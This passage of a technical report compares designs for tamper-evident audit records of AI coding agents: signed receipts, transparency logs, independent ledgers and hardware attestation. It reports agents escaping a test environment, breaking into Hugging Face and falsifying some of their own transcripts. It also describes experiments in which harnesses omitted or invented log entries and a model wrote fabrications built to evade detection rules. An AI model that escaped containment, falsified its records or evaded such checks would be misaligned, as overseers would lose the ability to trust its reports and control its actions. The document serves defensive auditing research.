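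Other designs use one signature for a whole session. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) puts messages, tool calls, results and any available reasoning in one signed record. Entries refer to their parents by plain identifiers rather than hashes, so the format doesn't reveal changes made before signing. An auditor can see the failed test in context but needs the complete record to check the signature.

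NovaFabric also seals whole sessions. In ten test scenarios, Seyedkazemi Ardebili found that it recorded every expected model call and tool call made through the Model Context Protocol. Its completeness across all the kinds of evidence each scenario should have produced was only about 65%, because it doesn't yet capture some types of event. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that whoever holds the key can sign a false capsule that no later check will detect. Every platform-signed format has this weakness unless the auditor has outside evidence, such as an independent record or hardware attestation of the recorder.

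### Can an agent forge or omit its own records?

Hood (2026) makes a stronger claim for platform signatures in *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol*. AGTP-LOG is the transparency log for the Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), a proposed protocol for agents' requests. The platform that issues an agent's identity operates the log and signs every statement in it. Hood argues that the agent cannot "forge, alter, or omit its own audit records" because it doesn't control the platform's key.

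The claim about forgery holds if the agent cannot reach the key. The claim about omission holds only because the five types of event that AGTP-LOG requires support for all concern the agent's identity: its creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation. The platform carries out these changes itself, so the agent cannot hide them. None of the eight steps in the example is among them. If a platform also logged actions, an agent that found an unobserved route could still act without leaving an entry.

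Hood also assumes that the agent is the party under audit. In the example, the customer suspects the company, which runs the platform, holds the key and decides what enters the log. AGTP-LOG bars outsiders from submitting statements. Hood warns that a compromised operator could, among other things, refuse valid statements, backdate them or run two parallel logs. A dishonest operator could do the same, and the draft leaves its witness protocol to a future version. AGTP-LOG therefore suits a company that wants to audit its own agents, but is much less useful to a customer who suspects the company.

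### A key held at a gateway

A gateway can sign a record of each request it receives, including those it refuses. The agent then can't misreport the requests it sent through the gateway. A checkpoint inside the harness can do the same for local commands, which a network gateway misses.

Errico's AARM specification requires a signed receipt for every action. The receipt contains the usual fields of a log entry, plus the session's context when the system made the decision. Anyone with the public key must be able to verify the receipt offline.

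AARM doesn't require the receipts to form a chain, and only recommends chaining a separate log of the session's context. So a company could meet every mandatory requirement and still discard the receipt for step 3. But the context in each receipt should include the session's earlier actions, so the test would still appear in the receipts for steps 4 to 7. To remove it, the company would have to sign new versions of all four.

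Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, built a checkpoint for two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. It handles each request as follows:

1. An adapter translates the request into a common form.
2. The checkpoint compares it with the company's rules and decides whether to allow it.
3. The checkpoint writes the decision to a hash-chained log, along with hashes of the rules and the translated request, and waits until the entry is safely on disk.
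4. It returns the decision to the agent's runtime.
5. Later, the company can sign a receipt for a chosen entry and export that day's log up to that point as evidence.

The receipt repeats some fields from the log entry, such as the decision. Zhou tested the verifier by signing deliberately inconsistent receipts and found that it lacked five comparisons. For example, it checked the signature and the hashes but didn't compare the two decisions, so it could accept a receipt whose decision contradicted the log entry it named. After Zhou added the comparisons, the verifier rejected the same receipts.

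A second fault was in the translation, where the Codex adapter joined a command's arguments with spaces. In the example, `pytest -k "not empty_input"` passes two arguments, while `pytest -k not empty_input` passes three and means something different. Both would become the same text and get the same hash, so no later check could show which one the agent had requested.

Even a consistent receipt shows only that the checkpoint allowed the command, not that the runtime ran it. In Zhou's tests, the checkpoint added a median of 85 milliseconds per action, or about 0.7 seconds over the eight steps.

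### A key held by the receiving service

Figuera argues that the service an agent calls should sign the receipt, because it observed the call and is separate from the operator. In Sello, the resulting design, the push would work like this:

1. The agent presents an authorisation token to the code host. The token contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner, and the token's issuer has signed it.
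2. The host verifies the token and performs or refuses the push.
3. The host writes a receipt with hashes of the request and response, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt to the owner's key and signs the encrypted version with its own key.
5. It publishes the signed receipt in a transparency log, labelled with a hash of the token.

The owner later searches the log for that label, verifies the signature and the inclusion proof, and decrypts the receipt. The agent can't substitute another encryption key to keep the owner from reading the receipt, because doing so would invalidate the token's signature.

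Neither the agent nor the operator can forge such a receipt without the host's key, but the host can sign a false one, alone or in collusion with the operator. The receipt identifies a token rather than an agent, so an employee who copied the token could push in the agent's name. The receipts also can't cover local steps such as the failed test.

The owner may not receive every receipt. Sello doesn't chain receipts together, so if a log returns only ten out of twenty, those ten still pass every check. The owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log or having services publish to several logs. Sello relies on the time a log added a receipt to decide whether the receipt predates the theft of a service's key. Its reference log is Sigstore's Rekor, whose second version returns no signed time and has no search index, so a service that used that version would need substitutes for both.

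Sello also assumes the owner and the operator are different parties. In the example, the company is probably both, so the code host would encrypt the receipts to the company the customer suspects. The token would have to contain the customer's or auditor's key instead. Figuera suggests adding a regulator as a second recipient but hasn't built this.

Creating a 467-byte receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop with a simulated log. Adoption is the harder problem. According to Figuera, no service issues these receipts or currently has a reason to. Figuera hopes regulators will require them or payment systems will make them a condition of settlement.

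| Key holder | Lies the signature rules out, if the key is safe | Lies that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Another agent signs in its name | The agent invents, changes or omits actions |
| Platform | The agent invents a signed record | The platform's owner signs a false pass, omits the failure or signs two histories |
| Gateway | The agent misreports a request that passed through | The agent uses another route; the gateway's owner signs a false decision |
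| Receiving service | The agent or operator invents a call | The operator hides local actions; the service lies; somebody else uses the token |

### Two receipts for one push

At step 7, the company could sign the identifier of this capsule, shown here without some administrative fields:

```
{
  "capsule_id": "e61b07...",
  "action_id": "push-4418",
  "operator": "Example Software",
  "developer": "coding-agent 2.4",
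  "timestamp": "2026-10-01T09:58:31Z",
  "disposition": {
    "decision": "accept",
    "approver": "policy",
    "human_disposed": false
  },
  "effect": {
    "type": "git_push",
    "status": "confirmed",
    "effect_attestation": "gate_executed",
    "external_ref": "9f2c41...",
    "request_digest": "80a3d2...",
    "response_digest": "1c96fe..."
  },
  "chain": {
    "parent_capsule_id": "b7750c...",
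    "relation": "follows"
  }
}
```

The value `gate_executed` means the recorder observed the push directly rather than relying on another program's report. The parent is the capsule for the commit at step 6, and "follows" is a link the company added to the registered ones.

The code host could sign a Sello receipt for the same push. After decryption, and converted from binary to JSON, it might look like this:

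```
{
  "agent-identifier": "agent-52d8...",
  "action-type": "git/push",
  "action-input-hash": "f40b19...",
  "action-output-hash": "6ae385...",
  "result-status": "success",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-01T09:58:30Z",
  "service-defined-fields": {
    "repository": "example/parser",
    "branch": "main",
    "commit": "9f2c41..."
  }
}
```

The two sets of hashes don't match, although both parties are honest, because the harness hashed the command it ran and the text it got back, while the host hashed the network request and its reply. An auditor can connect the receipts only through the commit's identifier, and Sello leaves it up to the host whether to include that identifier.

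| Dispute | What the company's receipt would prove | What the host's receipt would prove |
|---|---|---|
| The company denies the push | That the company admitted it, if the customer kept a copy | That somebody used the agent's token to make it |
| The host denies receiving the push | Only that the company claimed to see a response | That the host admitted receiving it |
| The company blames an employee | That the company had earlier attributed the push to the agent | Nothing, if the employee could have used the token |
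| The company claims the first test passed | That the log has changed, if the linked capsules included the failure | Nothing |

Only the company's receipt can help with the failed test, and only if somebody outside the company obtained it before the dispute. The harness could arrange this simply when it pushes at step 6, by putting h₅, the head of its hash chain after step 5, in the commit message. The commit's identifier covers the message, so the host's receipt for commit `9f2c41...` would also fix the first six log entries, including entry 3. The host wouldn't learn the test's result, but the company couldn't later replace the log without contradicting the commit. This would work even if the host signs no receipts, as long as the host or the customer kept the commit.

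### Receipts for refused actions

If the agent had also tried to push to a protected release branch and the platform had stopped it, a log of successful actions would omit the attempt. Mih requires a capsule for every verdict, including refusals, errors and timeouts, and argues that a log of successes alone can't show that the safeguards ever worked. AARM also requires receipts for denials.

A capsule for a blocked action must not record any effect. A request awaiting a person's decision gets its own capsule, and the decision goes into a second capsule that supersedes the first without changing it. If two managers make conflicting decisions, the earlier capsule in the log counts and the verifier reports the later one. AARM also requires a follow-up receipt when someone resolves a postponed action or it times out.

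Refusals are easier to fabricate than successes because a blocked push, unlike a successful one, leaves no change in the repository to check the receipt against. A company could invent refusals to make its controls look strict. It could also label an automatic approval as human, because the capsule format requires only that the two fields about human approval agree.

A refusal signed by the receiving service is better evidence. Sello has a "denied" result for requests that the service itself rejects. If the code host signs such a receipt for the release branch and the company's log contains a "blocked" capsule for the same attempt, the company's account is wrong, because the request reached the host. If a push times out and the harness gets no answer, the host's receipt can also show whether the push succeeded.

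### Receipts for delegated actions

Delegating a step to another company's agent can produce an independent record of work that only one company would otherwise have recorded. Suppose the coding agent asks a testing agent at another company to run the test at step 3. The first company signs a capsule for the request. The second signs a capsule for the result, exit code 1, and includes the hash of the request. The first company then signs for the result it received. If the first company later deletes its own records of the failure, the second company's capsule still exists and refers to the missing request.

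Mih's format has a separate field for citing another party's records, since the parent link is only for a producer's own sequence. It also grades how much of the other party's evidence a capsule includes. The highest grade, `full_bilateral`, should mean that both parties signed the result. But the basic verifier checks only that the references are well formed and that the producer has marked the other party's part as substantive. It doesn't fetch that part or check its signature. A company could earn the highest grade with an invented hash, so an auditor has to obtain and verify the other receipt herself.

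Two matching receipts also don't show that the first agent had permission to delegate the task. AARM requires a system to preserve the identity of the person behind a delegated action, but Errico treats consistent authorisation and audit trails across several agents as an unsolved problem. With Sello, a service's receipt wouldn't show which agent called if both used the same token. If the second agent got a new token, the owner would need to know about it to find the receipts, because the search label is a hash of the token.

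### How settled the formats are

None of these formats is a standard. Anyone can submit an individual Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it carries no endorsement. Each version expires after at most six months unless a newer one replaces it. Drafts that an IETF working group has adopted, such as the SCITT interface SCRAPI, have more support but can still change. The preprints report tests that the systems' own developers ran.

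| Design | What one signature covers | How records are linked | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Action Capsule | The hash of one action's record | Optional parent identifier | Individual draft; version 04 expires on 1 March 2027 |
| Verifiable conversation records | A whole session | Plain identifiers within the record | Individual draft; version 00 expired on 29 August 2026 |
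| AGTP-LOG | One identity event | Merkle tree | Individual draft; version 02 expires on 27 November 2026 |
| AARM | One action and its context | Chaining recommended for the context only | Specification in a February 2026 preprint |
| NovaFabric | A whole session | Merkle log of sessions | Experimental software; September 2026 preprint |
| CATP | One decision and a hash of the exported log | Hash chain | Prototype; September 2026 preprint |
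| Sello | One encrypted receipt | Merkle log | Prototype with no adopters; May 2026 preprint |

Some of the drafts still contradict themselves. Mih's draft permits three kinds of approver in one section and two in another. Hood's has a more serious problem, which is that its requirements are circular. An agent's identifier is the hash of its identity document, and that document must contain the log receipt for its own registration. But the statement that the platform registers to get the receipt must already include the identifier. The platform therefore needs the hash before it can finish the document. This would be possible only if the hash left out the receipt, and the draft doesn't provide for that.

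The formats also differ in what a receipt may contain. AARM requires the identity of the human user. Mih forbids end-user identities, even as hashes, because registered capsules are permanent and the identity behind a hash can often be guessed. To satisfy both, a company could keep the full AARM receipt private and put a separate encrypted identifier in the capsule.

For the coding agent, per-action receipts from the harness would suit the dispute best, provided the harness chains them and sends the head of the chain outside the company during the run. A receipt from the code host would strengthen the evidence about the push. The company can build both on finished standards for signatures and transparency logs but should expect the field names to change. Mih's draft has already withdrawn one method of computing identifiers, which verifiers now keep only to check older capsules. The company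 should therefore store the exact signed bytes, the format version and a working verifier with each receipt.

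## When the component that writes the log cannot be trusted

Suppose somebody alters the company's harness so that it never logs failed tests. The agent takes eight steps, but the harness writes only seven entries, numbers them 0 to 6, then chains, signs and publishes them as usual. When the auditor examines the log weeks later, every check succeeds because nobody has changed the log since the harness wrote it.

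### Two runs that leave the same log

An honest harness could have written the same seven entries if the agent had made both edits before running any test:

| | Honest harness | Altered harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Made two edits, then ran the test once and passed | Made an edit, failed the test, made another edit and passed |
| Entries in the log | Seven | The same seven |
| Hash chain, signature, proofs and cosignatures | Valid | Valid |
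| "No test failed during this run" | True | False |

The altered harness can copy the honest one's version number and hash into its entries, so those fields don't help an auditor tell the two apart. If she reads only the log and its proofs, she has identical bytes in both cases, and any method she applies to them gives the same answer. That answer must be wrong in one case, because a test failed under the altered harness and none failed under the honest one.

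*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves this in general, using the argument about the two harnesses with the details removed. A "world" is one possible history, together with the records it leaves. A rule for judging claims returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable", and it is "sound" if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. The lemma is that if a sound rule is given the same records in two worlds, and the claim is true in only one of them, the rule must return "undecidable" in both.

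A corollary extends this from one pair of worlds to a whole class of audits. If the audited party could always take one more forbidden action without changing the independent records that the rule reads, then a sound rule can never return "supported" for the claim that the party took no forbidden action. If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If it is true, there is a second possible world in which the party takes one forbidden action and leaves it out of its log. The rule reads the same records in both worlds, so by the lemma it can't return "supported" in either.

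Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints held by outsiders protect the entries that the audited party submits. If the party omits an action, none of those entries change, so more witnesses or a stronger signature algorithm would not help detect the omission.

### Testing the assumptions

The argument depends most on the premise that an extra action can leave the independent records unchanged. In the coding example, this is true of the code host's records, which cover only the issue and the push, but some other records do change. The harness normally sends the output of each command back to the model, so the company that serves the model receives the failed test result. The operating system also starts a second test process. An auditor who can get a record of either event from somebody she trusts can tell the two runs apart.

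Which log writers an auditor can trust depends on whom the auditor suspects. *Auditable Claims* treats the agent and the team that runs it as the audited party, and assumes that other writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record what passes through them. That assumption suits a company investigating one of its own teams. But a customer who suspects the company's management has to treat every team as part of the audited party, including the one that runs the gateway.

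The model also assumes that the audited party never records an action it didn't take. Without this assumption, the log is even weaker evidence, because more histories could have produced the same entries. If a harness can invent entries, an entry in its log no longer proves that the action happened.

Soundness is a strict standard, because a sound rule can never be wrong, whereas real auditors accept some risk of error. Suppose the auditor thinks the first version of an edit fails its test half the time, and that there is a 1% chance the harness hides failures. If the log contains no failure, the chance that the harness hid one is

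(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5) ≈ 1%.

If she instead puts the chance of a dishonest harness at 30%, the result is about 23%. The difference comes entirely from her opinion of the harness, and a valid signature gives her no reason to change it. Reviewed source code, provenance or a hardware-protected recorder might give her one.

### Entries written after a compromise

Schneier and Kelsey pointed out that when an intruder takes over partway through a run, the limit applies only from that moment. If a harness uses their method and an intruder takes control of it just after step 4, entry 3 is safe, but the auditor can't rely on anything from step 5 onwards.

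The log doesn't record when the takeover happened, so the auditor has to learn that from another source, as she does when an owner revokes a stolen key. If the company itself altered the harness, the takeover happened before entry 0, so no entries are protected.

### What existing harnesses record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these problems affect harnesses that developers already use. The 28 falsified records that *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites come from this preprint. They first posted it in September 2026 and later added tests.

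A review of 16 agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept no suitable record. The other three kept append-only logs that the framework wrote itself, one of them with a checksum. Claude Code wasn't in the sample because its source code isn't public.

A language model judged each framework from its source code and had to quote the file and line behind every verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that qualified. In this part of the audit, people reviewed only the disputed verdict, and they agreed with the first model. Two people also re-judged 33 verdicts about other properties and agreed with the model on 26, just under the 80% standard that Dai and colleagues had set. The requirement was strict, since a chain that a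 framework signs over its own log would not have met it. But a more lenient requirement would have changed little, because only one framework had even a checksum.

To test a dishonest log writer, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the coding tool aider and made aider falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out one of the model's replies. In another 14, it added a false claim that the model had re-run the whole test suite and that every test had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs. This was almost inevitable, because the chain covers whatever aider writes, so the result demonstrates the argument but isn't independent evidence for it.

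The findings about SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, are more surprising because nobody had modified it. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, or adds an argument that the harness doesn't accept, the harness rejects the reply and requests another. It saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 19 records lacked at least one tool call. Of the model's 412 calls, 37 were missing. Of those, 21 were parallel calls, 14 had an unaccepted argument and 2 were missing for unknown reasons.

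The harness had refused nearly all of these calls, so most of what the records omitted was attempted but never carried out. An auditor could usually tell from the records which commands ran, but might not be able to tell whether the agent had ever tried to read a password file.

The size of the gap also depended on the model. An automated check found misleading SWE-agent records in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 runs actually had 19 misleading records, of which the check missed 4. A company could therefore make its logs much less complete by switching models, without changing the harness. The other four harnesses did far better. Of 365 unaltered records from all five, 33 were counted as misleading, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

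### Reading the log more carefully

A suspicious reader might still notice that a log doesn't make sense. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on 14 coding tasks, for at most seven minutes each, and gave the records to three language models and a panel of people. The records were useful for understanding the runs. With them, the models correctly named the fault in the code in 74% to 91% of cases, compared with at most 17% with the finished code alone.

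The readers were much worse at judging the records themselves. Dai and colleagues took 115 records and altered each in one place, by removing, changing or adding something. They then showed readers the originals and the altered copies separately:

| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Original records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
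| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but largely because it flagged so many records. If one log in a hundred were altered, only about 2% of Gemini's flags would be correct, compared with about 9% of Claude's. Clumsier alterations would be easier to detect than these, because Dai and colleagues had revised their method until a strong model, shown both versions of a log side by side, could not reliably pick the altered one.

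Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones, so its doubts did not help identify omissions. Claude identified all 14 fabricated claims, while DeepSeek flagged 11, the same number as for the honest records.

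The models also overestimated how much of their evidence went beyond the agent's own words. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and say whether each passage rested on more than those words. By a mechanical count, 69% of Claude's quotations did, but Claude put the share at about 87%. For Gemini, the count was 41% and its own figure was about 96%. A better model might spot more inconsistencies in a badly falsified log, but the log from the altered harness at the start of this section contains none.

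### Comparing the log with a second record

A harness has to call the model, and it has to run commands and change files on a machine, so Dai and colleagues propose recording both kinds of activity in a separate ledger. A proxy between the harness and the model saves every request and reply. Another recorder saves every process that starts, its exit code and every change to a file. The harness can't write to this ledger, whose rows form a hash chain with a public timestamp on the latest one.

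A program then divides the harness's log into units, such as one reply from the model, one command or one result, and compares them with the model traffic in both directions. If L is the set of units in the ledger and R is the set in the harness's record, then

omissions = L − R

fabrications and changes = R − (L ∪ X),

where X contains text that the harness legitimately writes without sending it to the model. Each log format needs its own rule for finding the units, which took between 15 and 26 lines of code. A further check compares the exit codes in the log with those that the operating system reported.

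Both sides of the ledger are necessary, as the example shows. Here are three ways an altered harness could hide the failed test at step 3:

| What the harness does | Model traffic in the ledger | Processes in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the test out of its log | The command and the failure | A test process with exit code 1 |
| Logs a pass but sends the model the real result | The failure | A test process with exit code 1 |
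| Logs a pass and also tells the model that the test passed | A false pass | A test process with exit code 1 |

In the last case, the log and the model traffic agree because the harness put the same false information in both. Dai and colleagues tested this in 14 runs. In 11 of them, the agent ran a test that failed and the harness reported a pass. Checking the exit codes caught the false report in all 11 and raised no alarm in 14 runs with accurate reporting. The false reports did less harm to the code than they had predicted, because the agent still fixed the fault in 12 of the 14 runs with the falsifying harness.

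An exit code shows little about what a test covered. If the agent skips the difficult test, as in the earlier example, the process still returns 0, and that exit code is accurate. The ledger helps in this case only because it also contains the command, including the option that skipped the test.

The comparison has to be mechanical, because giving the ledger to the models as extra reading hardly changed how often they named the fault. In the two runs where the false pass left the code broken, Claude correctly reported this from the harness's record alone, but changed its answer when it also had the ledger, whose model traffic included the false result. Two runs are very little evidence, but they suggest that a second record can mislead a reader who doesn't consider where each part of it came from.

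### How well the comparison worked

The tests became progressively closer to a real audit:

| Records | Falsifications found | Honest records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider, made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Records used to develop the rules, with the originals available | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| New records, read one at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Runs with all rules fixed beforehand, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
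| The other two harnesses, added later under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm among the 115 new records understates the false-alarm rate, because Dai and colleagues wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the comparison flagged 37 honest records, nearly a third. Most of these alarms had the same harmless cause. The output of a run's last command is often not sent back to the model, so it is missing from the model traffic. An auditor working with a new log format should expect a similar rate of false alarms at first.

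The runs with rules fixed beforehand don't have this problem, and they are the strongest evidence in the study. Zero false alarms there means the comparison never flagged an honest record as containing something invented or changed. It did report omissions in 15 of the 84 records, but these were all tool calls that SWE-agent really had dropped. The rules could also detect mismatches. When Dai and colleagues compared 199 honest records with the ledger of a different task, the program flagged every one.

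One of the two falsifications it missed changed a failed test to a pass in the last output of a run. For the two harnesses added later, five of the 52 detections depend on a correction that Dai and colleagues made to their scoring script after seeing the results. They also gave a model the rules and asked it to write fabrications that the rules would miss. The original rules caught 65 of its 100 attempts over two rounds. A repaired version, finished between the rounds, caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

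The ledger takes few resources to run. The proxy added about a millisecond to each call. The ledger needs to store 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, although the prototype stored 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step.

These results come from 14 short tasks, five harnesses and a single operator. Dai and colleagues also fixed rules before the runs that let the harness connect only to the logging proxy. A coding agent in real use has to download packages and push to a repository, and each extra connection needs its own record, such as a receipt signed by the receiving service.

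If the ledger shows a test process that is missing from the harness's log, the harness may have dropped an entry, or a developer may have run the test by hand on the same machine. The ledger should therefore record which process started which. It also holds a second full copy of the company's prompts and code. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that such records keep only the fields an audit needs, with limits on access and retention.

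### Who keeps the second record

Dai and colleagues assume that the operator, which runs both the harness and the ledger, is honest. In the coding example, the operator is the suspect and could edit both records to match. Sending the head of the ledger to witnesses during the run would prevent a change weeks later. This wouldn't help if the company controlled the ledger's recorder from the start, because the audited party would then be writing the ledger too.

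The model provider may have its own copy of the traffic. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the runs whose rules were fixed beforehand, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. For those runs, an auditor who distrusted the operator could have used the provider's copies instead of the model traffic in the ledger.

But matching copies don't prove that the ledger is complete. Dai and colleagues requested each copy by its identifier, and an auditor can't request a call if the operator has deleted its identifier from the ledger. To detect the deletion, she would need the provider's own list of calls, or at least the total number. She has some protection because harnesses usually resend the conversation so far with every request. The failed test at step 3 would then also appear in the requests for steps 4 to 7, and the company would have to remove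 all of them to hide it. Calls at the end of a run aren't repeated in later requests, so the company could remove them without leaving this trace, just as it could cut entries from the end of a hash chain.

The provider may not have every copy either. It returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls for the two harnesses added later, which receive the model's replies as a stream. Dai and colleagues collected their copies within a day, but in the example nobody asks about the failed test for weeks, so the customer's contract should require someone to collect the copies, or their hashes, soon after each run.

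Model traffic covers only what the harness sent to the model, so the exit codes still come from a recorder on the operator's machine. If the harness also sent the model false information, the provider's copies would contain the same false information. When an AI developer runs agents on its own models, the provider and the operator are the same company.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a question of evidence

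In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators then had to work out what the agents had done, partly from records the agents had produced.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports an analysis of the "full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face did not yet know which model had powered the agents. Its later technical timeline, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the record more cautiously, as about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July that the investigators "were able to recover". The investigators found these actions in the agent's logs on a code sandbox it had used, and matched them with logs from Hugging Face's own platform.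 They deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted content. The number of actions that left no recoverable trace is unknown.

This was a comparison of two accounts, one written by the attacker's side and the other by the victim. Dai and colleagues automated a similar comparison, but here nobody had arranged it in advance. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines. Schneier and Kelsey's guarantee doesn't cover anything that machine logged locally afterwards. The agents didn't necessarily alter those logs, but matching logs from elsewhere are more valuable because they could have.

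Hugging Face stated some findings more strongly than others. It "found no evidence" that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets, a finding that depends on how much evidence survived. It described its published packages and container images as "verified clean", which refers to a check of the files themselves.

Neither company could explain the incident from its own records. Hugging Face had a record of the attacker's actions but didn't know who the attacker was, and OpenAI hadn't connected its agents with the break-in. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day about credentials it had found during its investigation. The developer Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials, which was how OpenAI realised both companies were investigating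 the same incident.

OpenAI had earlier evidence too. Its monitoring had raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to a test run but decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal package service, so they shut it down and preserved its storage. That storage could help explain the earlier compromise, but not the intrusion that began after it was preserved.

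METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the closest outside view of OpenAI's records. A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another.

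| Record | Who produced it | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's logs on a code sandbox | The attacking side | Actions missing from the logs; some encrypted content |
| Platform logs | Hugging Face | The model behind the agents; anything altered on a compromised machine |
| Transcripts of agent runs | OpenAI's test system | False passages; missing activity; why some runs ended |
| Messages and files between agents | The agents | Conversations held elsewhere; exact times |
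| Storage of the package service | OpenAI's service, which agents had taken over | Everything after 5 July |

The agents tried to falsify their own transcripts and sometimes succeeded. METR found false passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which showed a different command from the one that ran. That figure counts only the falsification METR recognised, all of which was on a small scale. A hash chain over those transcripts would still have verified, because the false command was already there when the system wrote the entry.

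It was difficult to recognise in so much material. The researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and Hugging Face also used language models to analyse its logs. Models were poor at spotting altered records in the study by Dai and colleagues, so the models in either investigation may have missed careful falsifications.

METR also depended on OpenAI for its data. When its second draft report pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts. That set still lacked a small fraction of the activity, and METR had to reconstruct the timestamps. The researchers could not explain why a large share of two separate batches of agents stopped early on 12 July. A transcript that ends early doesn't show by itself whether the agent stopped or only the recording did.

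## Tying the recorder to known code with hardware attestation

An altered harness can log the approved harness's hash, so the auditor uses hardware attestation to get the hash from the processor instead. The processor hashes the code as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the software can't read. If the company loads a harness that drops failed tests, its hash won't match the approved one.

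### How a processor measures code

A measurement is a hash of code, taken before the code runs. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334; Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes a computer that starts in stages. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader and then runs it. The bootloader does the same with the operating system's kernel, which can then hash and run an application, such as the recorder.

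Each stage has to store its measurement where later stages can't erase it. Many computers have a small security chip for this, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). It has a register P that software can change only by adding to it:

P ← H(P ‖ H(code)).

This is a hash chain, and the chip keeps only its head. A dishonest recorder can't remove its own hash, because the kernel added it before the recorder started.

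Newer server processors also offer trusted execution environments, which protect a program's memory from the rest of the machine. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect the memory of a whole virtual machine, and the processor measures the virtual machine's initial contents at launch. This suits a recorder whose owner is under suspicion, because the owner's administrators can start or stop the virtual machine but aren't supposed to be able to read or change its memory.

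Suppose an auditor wants to know what is running before the agent starts work:

1. She sends the recorder a nonce n, a random number she has just chosen.
2. Inside its protected memory, the recorder creates a key pair and gives the processor the hash H(n ‖ pk), where pk is the public key.
3. The processor adds its own measurement m of the loaded code and returns Sign(chip key, m ‖ H(n ‖ pk)).
4. She checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, recomputes the hash, and compares m with the measurement she expects.

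The software can set pk but not m. The nonce stops the company from replaying an old signature from when the server ran unaltered code. Including pk stops the company from passing the check with an unaltered recorder on one server while an altered one on another writes the log. The altered recorder doesn't have the private key, so it can't produce signatures that verify under pk.

Birkholz and colleagues point out that a nonce shows only that the processor signed after the auditor chose it. The measurement may be much older, and the software's state can change immediately afterwards. If an intruder exploits a bug in the recorder on Tuesday, the processor may still report Monday's measurement on Wednesday.

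An auditor who arrives weeks after the run is too late to send a nonce. RFC 9334 describes an alternative called an epoch identifier, which an outside party distributes to everyone at intervals. A witnessed checkpoint from a busy public transparency log could serve as one, since the company couldn't have predicted it. If the processor's signed statement includes that checkpoint and the recorder registers the statement in the same log, the auditor knows that the processor signed it between two checkpoints.

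### Who decides whether to trust the measurement

RFC 9334 separates the jobs of producing, checking and using this evidence:

| Role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its own state | The server that runs the recorder |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The build platform |
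| Verifier | Compares the evidence with those values and signs a result | An outside firm |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | A service that holds the log-signing key; later, the auditor |

A genuine processor will sign a recorder's measurement whether or not the recorder is honest. The verifier has to reject a dishonest recorder's measurement, so the company in the example shouldn't control the verifier or its list of approved measurements.

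The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the "passport" model, the attester gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. The passport model suits a log that somebody may read weeks later, because the recorder can store the result with the entries. The recorder should also store the original evidence, so that an auditor who doubts the verifier can repeat the check.

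### From source code to a signing key

The measurement is of little use until the auditor can connect it to code that somebody has read. SLSA provenance provides most of that connection, but `c07d5e...`, the hash in the earlier provenance statement, is the hash of a compressed release file. The processor measures a virtual machine built from that file, which gives a different hash. The build platform should therefore build the whole virtual machine image and list m as a second subject in the provenance.

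The chain then runs as follows:

1. A reviewer reads the recorder's source at commit `5b80e2...`.
2. The build platform signs provenance that ties this commit to the image and to m.
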